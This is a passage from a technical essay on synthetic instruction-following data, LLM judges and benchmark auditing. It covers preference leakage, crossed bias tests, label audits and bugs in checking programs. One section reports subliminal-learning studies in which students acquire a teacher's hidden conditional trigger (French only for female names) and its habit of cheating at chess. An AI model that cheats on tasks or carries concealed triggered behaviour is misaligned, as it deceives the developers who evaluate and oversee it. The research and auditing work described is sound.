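Telling the judge to be fair didn't help, which is unsurprising if the judge can't detect its own bias. The only large improvement came from contextual calibration, which estimates the bias from a set-aside group of similar examples and adjusts the judge's score. This takes more work than changing a prompt because a developer needs suitable examples for each kind of case. If people have to label those examples, using a model as the judge saves less.

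The paraphrasing result seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which rewriting the answers nearly halved the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini. The two experiments used different measures and models, and each of the earlier rewrites targeted a specific feature. A general paraphrase may leave enough of the original style for the bias to persist.

It's also somewhat unclear which bias the remedies corrected. The main text describes pairs in which one answer came from a GPT-4 student, but according to the appendix, the other came from GPT-4 itself. If so, the error bias would reflect both preference leakage and GPT-4's preference for its own answers. The result still supports calibration as a remedy for biased judging, but it's weaker evidence about preference leakage in particular.

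### How much this matters for published rankings

The conditions for preference leakage are common. Li and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all used GPT-4 to judge models that had learned from GPT output. To estimate the effect, they compared AlpacaEval 2.0 with LMArena, where people vote for the better answer. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena, and GPT-4 ranked one place higher. Three related models are too few to establish the size of the effect, and the two rankings differ in other ways besides the judge.

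The original generators and judges all date from 2024. The team later tested Qwen3 students from 2025 and found average scores of 24% to 32%, so newer students didn't remove the bias. But those students still learned from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which also judged them. The results don't show how much current judges favour their students, so a developer would have to measure this for the models in use.

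### Subliminal learning

In preference leakage, a student seems to learn habits that are visible in the generator's answers. A student can also acquire traits that a reader can't find in the text. Cloud and colleagues first described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual experiment. A developer gives a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it to love cats. The teacher then answers unrelated prompts, such as requests to continue a list of numbers. The developer trains a student on those answers and asks the student what its favourite animal is. If the student now favours cats, it has learned the trait from data unrelated to cats.

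The effect is most reliable when the teacher and student share a base model, meaning both started as copies of the same trained model. This setup is common, as in *Self-Instruct*.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to instruction following. The team trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. This model then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, after the team had removed prompts and answers that mentioned counting letters or spelling. When the team trained a fresh copy of the original model on these answers, its letter-counting accuracy rose to 44.1%.

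As a control, another copy trained on the same 11,000 prompts with the original model's answers. Its accuracy was 26.6%, no better than before. The prompts and training settings were identical, so the improvement must have come from the teacher's answers. When training changed only certain parts of the models, the student reached 59.8%.

Letter counting can also appear in tests of instruction following. A student could therefore improve on a constraint such as "use the letter q five times" after training on data that contain no similar constraint. The test score would correctly reflect an improvement in the skill, but a developer who examined the training data would find nothing to explain it.

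The same study found that more worrying behaviour can spread this way. One teacher had learned to answer in French only when a prompt included a female name. Its students, trained only on its number sequences, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on the others. In another experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at a chess game tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In these experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which carry more information than the text alone. Dubiński and colleagues present their findings as proof that such transfer is possible and don't claim to know how often it happens in ordinary training.

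### Why a shared base model matters

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which can be represented as a list of numbers called a steering vector. This shift slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including the numbers it generates. A copy of the same model trained to imitate that output learns a similar shift, which makes it favour cats too.

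The same direction would mean something else in a different model. Blank and colleagues found that steering a model towards a trait helped it predict text from a teacher with that trait when both were the same model, but steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. The explanation may be incomplete, however, because Dubiński and colleagues found that the best steering vector raised letter-counting accuracy to only 48.8%, while the best student reached 59.8%.

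How strictly the models must match is still in dispute. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers, its accuracy was 9.5%, about the same as the control's 9.3%. Other studies found weak transfer between different models:

- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a cat-loving Qwen teacher wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student then named cats as its favourite in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.
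- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small models that shared different parts of their history. Nearly all students of the same model (97%) showed a stronger preference than any control student, compared with 14% when teacher and student had different architectures.

Some traits may pass between models more easily through text than through numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary language. A preference may affect a writer's tone or choice of examples in ways that any model can learn, while skill at counting letters may not affect the text in this way. Using a different base model is therefore a useful but incomplete precaution.

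Some researchers doubt that the effect matters much in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended heavily on the training method. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights, and it disappeared when the team trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. These results suggest that subliminal learning is real but too sensitive to the set-up for anyone to predict its size in a particular project.

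### Why answers carry more than instructions

When developers fine-tune a model on instructions and answers, they usually train it to predict only the answer. Yang and colleagues did this in the first stage of training for ImpRIF. In simplified form, the quantity that they reduced for each sample is:

loss = −log p(reasoning and answer | instruction)

The instruction appears only after the vertical bar, as something the model reads. The training rewards the model for imitating the reasoning and answer, but doesn't directly reward it for imitating how the generator worded the instruction. If the teacher's traits are hidden in small choices of words or numbers, the student learns them mainly from the text it has to predict.

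A developer who uses a model to write complex instructions can therefore avoid most of this risk by getting the answers from people or an unrelated model. The generated instructions still influence what the student practises, as the shared pool in ImpRIF shows. They could also transmit traits more directly if the developer trained the student to predict the instructions as well as the answers.

Having the student write its own answers doesn't always prevent it from acquiring the teacher's preferences. Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next word or part of a word. The student still acquired the teacher's preference for an animal, because the probabilities showed how the teacher would have continued the text. A reward from a program that counts words doesn't contain this information.

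A model can also pass on a trait by selecting training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method in which a model with a given trait only selects from existing comparisons of answers. Students trained on the selection can acquire the trait. A generator that also decides which human-written answers to keep may therefore pass on some of its preferences through those answers.

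## Choosing models for each role and auditing the result

Few developers can afford a different model family for every role and a person for every check. A limited budget is best spent first on whatever determines which answers count as correct, because a mistake there affects every model's score.

### Assigning the roles

The first step is to work out which constraints a program can check, such as "use no more than 50 words", so that a judge has fewer to interpret. The generator can draft the program, but someone should run it on a few good and bad answers before trusting it.

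The judge is the role for which a different model family matters most. In the translation experiments of Xu and colleagues, all three models showed more bias towards themselves when they scored translations than when they only wrote the texts. The judge should also be unrelated to any model whose answers were used to train the models under test, though a developer can't always find out which models those were.

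Human review helps most with the checklists, where a misread constraint can do about as much harm as a wrong answer key. Correcting a checklist item corrects the score of every answer to that instruction, while correcting a judge's verdict corrects only one answer's score. Suppose a developer has 500 instructions and 40 hours of a careful reader's time. The reader could spend 25 hours reading every instruction with its checklist, at three minutes each, then five hours on 100 instructions that the validator rejected and ten hours on 200 verdicts on which two judges disagreed.

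After that, any remaining money can go toward a separate validator, then more generators. Extra generators matter most when a test compares models that perform similarly, because pooling several models' questions removed most of the self-bias in SILENCER.

| Role | Training set | Test of models | Test of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | One strong model | Two or more families if close rivals are under test | Two or more families |
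| Validator | The generator will often do | Another family, if it is about as capable | Another family, then people |
| Checklists | People read a sample | People correct all of them | People correct all of them |
| Training answers | A family unrelated to the later judge | – | – |
| Judge | Programs where possible | Programs, then a family that is not under test | People supply the correct verdicts |

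One strong model can reasonably write and validate the instructions for a training set and draft their checklists if programs supply the rewards. It can do the same for a test set if neither it nor a closely related model is being tested, an unrelated judge scores the answers, and people correct the checklists. It may even judge the answers itself when the models being tested are much weaker and differ widely, as in Xu and colleagues' ranking of three open models.

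Sometimes there is no good alternative. In early trials, Xu and colleagues found that those three open models couldn't write usable test texts in low-resource languages, which left only the frontier models they wanted to compare.

### When the independent validator is weaker

An independent checker is useful only if it can find the faults. Even if a small model from another family doesn't share the generator's misreadings, it may miss more of them because it can't follow a nested condition.

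Two earlier results give a rough estimate of when a validator from another model family is better than self-checking. DeepSeek-R1 missed 8% of the contradictions that GPT-4o wrote for ConInstruct. If R1 favoured its own work as much as the models in the medical-image study did, it would miss 17% to 42% of its own contradictions. A validator from another family would then be better than R1 if it missed 15%, as GPT-4o did in ConInstruct, but worse if it missed half.

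The range is wide and uses a figure from small models processing images, so a developer should measure both validators on the same faulty instructions. Fifty faults that people found in the generator's real output would be more informative than several hundred planted ones.

A developer can also use both models. The generator checks its own instructions and rejects any it finds faulty, while the weaker model only flags instructions for a person to read. The weaker model's false alarms then add reading time but don't remove sound instructions.

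### Another model family in DoGMaTiQ

In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the model that writes a checklist is related to the AI systems it helps to score. The systems wrote long reports from collections of news articles. A judge scored each report by counting how many of a set of questions it answered correctly, so the questions worked much like a checklist.

The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarise each source document and write one to six questions about it. The model had to write each answer before its question and could use only facts from the document. After duplicates were merged, a small classifier trained on human-written questions picked the best 20 for each topic. The team also ran a version in which Llama wrote the questions.

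The team then used each set of questions to rank 59 systems from a 2025 competition, and compared these rankings with one based on human-written questions. The same automatic judge did the scoring for all three. The Kendall correlation with the human-based ranking was 0.734 for Claude's questions and 0.319 for Llama's. Ignoring ties, about 87% of pairs of systems were in the same order as in the human-based ranking when Claude's questions were used, and about 66% when Llama's were.

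Ten of the 59 systems had used Llama to write questions and then built their reports around the answers, so their scores were inflated when Llama also wrote the test questions. When the team kept only each competitor's preferred system, leaving 12, the correlation for Llama's questions rose to 0.485, while the correlation for Claude's questions barely changed. This fits the explanation that using Llama for both tasks had distorted the ranking.

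The team credits both the change of model family and grounding the questions in documents. But Llama's questions also came from documents, and the team found them factually sound, so grounding alone didn't prevent the inflation. Llama may also have written worse questions, since they were less well suited to the person requesting the report. Separating these explanations would require running the ten systems with Claude, and the team expects Claude's questions would then inflate the systems' scores.

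The benefit looks smaller when compared against a ranking for which people wrote the questions and scored the reports. The rankings from Claude's and Llama's questions both had a correlation of 0.505 with that human ranking. Claude's questions did better only on a version of the measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking (0.383 against 0.287).

The Claude version also used Llama to choose between different wordings of a question and remove implausible answers. So if changing the model family did help, changing only the model that wrote the questions was enough.

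Grounding still helps with complex instructions because it makes errors easier to find. The checklist can quote the words in the instruction that support each item. A reader can then see that nothing in the request for a lift notice supports "Does the notice apologise?"

### A crossed test for bias

A developer with two generators can test for self-bias by having each model take both sets of items. Suppose the scores are:

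| | Items A wrote | Items B wrote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Model B | 74 | 72 | 2 |

A's extra advantage on its own items is:

(80 − 70) − (74 − 72) = 8 points

As with the Qwen models in *IndustrialKnowEval*, the subtraction removes any difference in difficulty between the two sets. It also removes any general difference in ability, since a model that is better at everything gains equally on both sets.

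The 8 points, however, combine A's advantage on A's items with B's advantage on B's, since the same sum can be rearranged as (80 − 74) − (70 − 72). A might have gained 8 points and B none, or each might have gained 4. Scores from unrelated models can help separate the two advantages. If three such models average 75 on A's items and 73 on B's, A's items are about 2 points easier. A's difference of 10 is then 8 points more than the difficulty predicts, while B's difference of 2 matches the prediction, so the whole advantage is A's.

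The cause is also unclear from the result. A may have misread some constraints in its checklists, or it may have written many instructions about layout and also be good at layout. If A also judged the answers, the 8-point advantage includes any bias in its scoring. An unrelated judge can rescore the same answers, and if the advantage drops to 3 points, A's scoring probably accounted for the other 5.

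Small tests can't detect an advantage of this size. If each score is the share of *n* instructions passed, and the four scores vary independently, the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(sum of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* over the four scores)

Here *s* is a score written as a fraction, such as 0.80. With 100 instructions from each generator, the margin is about 17 points, so an advantage of 8 points could easily be chance. With 500, the margin is just under 8 points. The true margin is usually smaller because both models tend to fail the same hard instructions, but 100 instructions per generator will rarely be enough.

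*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) used a design of this kind to test whether models understand software version rules, such as whether version 1.0.5 satisfies ">1". Claude, GPT and Gemini models each proposed 60 questions from the same prompts, and another 60 came from official test suites. Chen and Liu discarded the models' proposed answers. They used two independently written programs to supply the labels, and kept a question only if both programs gave the same answer.

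None of the six models tested had a statistically significant advantage on its own family's questions, and Gemini did significantly worse on its own. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage, at 10 points. With only 60 questions per source, chance could produce a gap that size, so the test can't rule out a moderate bias. If there was little bias, one reason may be that the programs left few wrong labels for a model to repeat.

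The same calculation applies to judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that when a judge scores its own answers higher than other models' answers, its answers may be better, so the gap alone doesn't show bias. If A and B both judge both sets of answers, a real difference in quality affects both judges' scores and cancels out when the two judges' scores are compared.

### How many instructions to read

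A sample with no faults is weaker evidence than it seems. If a share *p* of the instructions is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in *n* random ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 3% are faulty and you read 100, that chance is about 5%. As a rule of thumb, if you find no faults in *n* instructions, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

| Instructions read | Faulty ones found | Estimated fault rate | Plausible range |
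|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 6% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 1% |
| 200 | 5 | 2.5% | About 1% to 6% |
| 800 | 20 | 2.5% | About 1.6% to 3.8% |

Reading 200 instructions is usually enough to tell a good dataset from a bad one. Halving the range of uncertainty takes roughly four times as much reading. For a test of a few hundred instructions, it makes more sense to read them all.

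These ranges assume the reader notices every fault. In the grammar study by Tang and Qu, a single human judge caught only 47% of the bad pairs. If a reader catches half the faults, finding 5 in 200 suggests a fault rate nearer 5% than 2.5%. Two people reading separately will miss fewer, and the instructions they disagree on are often ambiguous.

A simple random sample also provides little information about rare types of instruction. If instructions with nested conditions make up 5% of a dataset, a sample of 100 will contain about five of them. The developer can draw extra instructions of that type and report their fault rate separately.

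Reading rejected instructions shows what the validator is removing. Suppose it keeps 820 of 1,000 instructions and rejects 180. A reader checks 200 of the kept instructions and finds 5 faulty, so about 20 of the 820 are probably faulty. The reader also checks 100 of the rejected instructions and finds 50 sound, so the 180 probably include about 90 sound and 90 faulty ones. By these estimates, the validator caught about 90 of 110 faulty instructions (around 81%) and wrongly rejected about 90 of 890 sound ones (around 10%).

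The first of these figures is imprecise because the range for the kept instructions means the validator may have caught anywhere from about 66% to 91% of the faults. Readers should see kept and rejected instructions mixed together, without the validator's verdicts, which could influence their own.

### Finding wrong labels from models' answers

Once several models have taken a test, their results can show which items to read first. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the properties of each question. In the version they used, the chance that a model's answer matches the key is:

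P(match) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The value *a* sets how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The chance of matching the key is *c* for a very weak model and *d* for an extremely strong one. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

Stronger models match the key more often on a sound item, but tend to match it less often if the key is wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fitted a curve to each item twice, first with *d* set to 1 and then with *d* set to 0, and flagged the item if the second curve fitted better.

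Land and Bikel applied this method to 114 models and seven existing tests of judging, knowledge and mathematics. It flagged 874 of 19,164 items. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had wrong labels. These figures rely on GPT-5.4, which weighed other strong models' arguments for and against each label. Land and Bikel read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted a doubtful label.

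In the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, a test of judges, the judge must pick which of four answers meets an exact constraint. Checking programs and people had both approved the labels, but the method flagged 23 of the 112 items it examined in this part (21%), compared with 5% overall.

One of these items required the word "aside" in the 15th sentence. The answer marked correct had the word in the fifth note of a list, while an answer marked wrong had it at the 15th position in a numbered list. Another item required at least ten palindromes of five letters or more. The answer marked correct contained seven and one marked wrong contained eight, so neither met the constraint. GPT-5.4 accepted the label on this item, apparently because it relied on other models' incorrect counts.

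Some of the 23 labels may be correct, because the method can flag a correct label when strong models prefer a fluent answer that breaks the constraint, as they sometimes do. The method can also miss a wrong label if the strong models make the same mistake, as they might with "biweekly". A person should review flagged items, and the developer still needs a random sample to find errors the models overlook.

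The method works less well with fewer models. Among the 100 most suspicious items, precision fell from 98% with all 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. With seven models, ranking the items by how many models disagreed with the key did slightly better, at 75%. A developer on a small budget can therefore skip the statistics and read the items on which the best models most often disagree with the key.

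Wrong labels can also point to contamination. On the tests of judging, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, matched 78% of the labels the method had flagged, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the same data or learned the same labelling patterns. Land and Bikel treat such agreement as a reason to inspect the training data, not as proof.

### Auditing the checking programs

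Tests scored entirely by programs also need an audit. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tested 15 models on up to 12 simultaneous constraints, with programs making all 369,753 checks. For the audit, Claude Opus 4.6 reread a sample of narrowly failing answers, 10 to 20 from each of nine groups of constraints. The study's author then checked every apparent error by hand.

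Fewer than 200 answers were enough to expose four kinds of bug:

- **Wrong text:** When a model quoted the instruction about marking its final answer, the program scored the quotation instead of the answer. This affected at least 7,581 rows of results.
- **False sentences:** The program counted tables and lists as sentences. In the sampled constraints on sentence order, this caused 33% to 59% of the narrow failures.
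- **Logic puzzles:** The program misread replies that contained more than one block of structured data, which produced 1,051 false failures. Fixing this would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on these puzzles from 15% to 59%.
- **Ordered lists:** The program couldn't read some layouts, which caused about 27% of the sampled failures on one type of constraint.

The author fixed the first three and rescored the answers, but the fourth remains. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the 15 models tested. This matters less here because it only flagged possible errors for a person to confirm, but it could still have missed bugs that hurt the other models.

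An earlier audit of a smaller version of the test found 5,733 scoring errors among 55,962 reported failures. The most common cause was a comment the model had added about its own work. For example, an essay might avoid the letter "j" throughout but fail because the model added a closing note that it had avoided "j". A model judge had agreed with the programs on all 300 answers in a separate sample. At the audit's error rate, 300 random checks should have contained about 20 errors, so either the sample left out the known errors or the judge missed them.

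Narrow failures are worth checking because a bug in the checking program often causes an almost correct answer to fail. But reading only failures will never reveal a program that is too lenient. In the study, 82.4% of the answers that passed a constraint requiring blocks of code contained empty blocks. A limited audit should include narrow failures, some passes and a small random sample, which is the only part that can be used to estimate the overall error rate.

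### What the documentation should state

Most of these checks depend on records that only the developer has. A dataset's documentation should therefore include:

| What to state | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| The model and exact version in each role, with dates | Find overlaps between the generator, validator, judge and models under test |
| The prompts for writing, validating, making checklists and judging | See which faults the validator had to look for, and repeat the process |
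| The number rejected at each stage, by composition type and number of constraints | See whether the filters removed mostly hard instructions |
| What people read, how many of them read it, whether they saw earlier verdicts, and how often they agreed | Judge how far to trust the labels |
| Scores with and without the synthetic items, and separately for each generator | Check whether the ranking depends on one model's instructions |
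| Known overlap with training data, including shared seeds, facts and constraint templates | Spot scores that reflect familiarity with the material |

Programs used for checking need version numbers as well. Chen and Liu list the exact release of every software library used to produce their labels, because how the libraries handle some version rules can change between releases.

The documentation's section on overlap with training data should also list any models under test that were trained on the generator's or judge's answers, and any for which this is unknown.

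The most useful addition is a field for each instruction that records where it came from and which model wrote it, published with every model's result on that instruction. Adding this takes almost no extra work. IF-RewardBench doesn't list a field for the instruction's source. With that field and the individual results, anyone could run the crossed test, recalculate the ranking without one generator's items, or repeat the search for wrong labels as stronger models appear.
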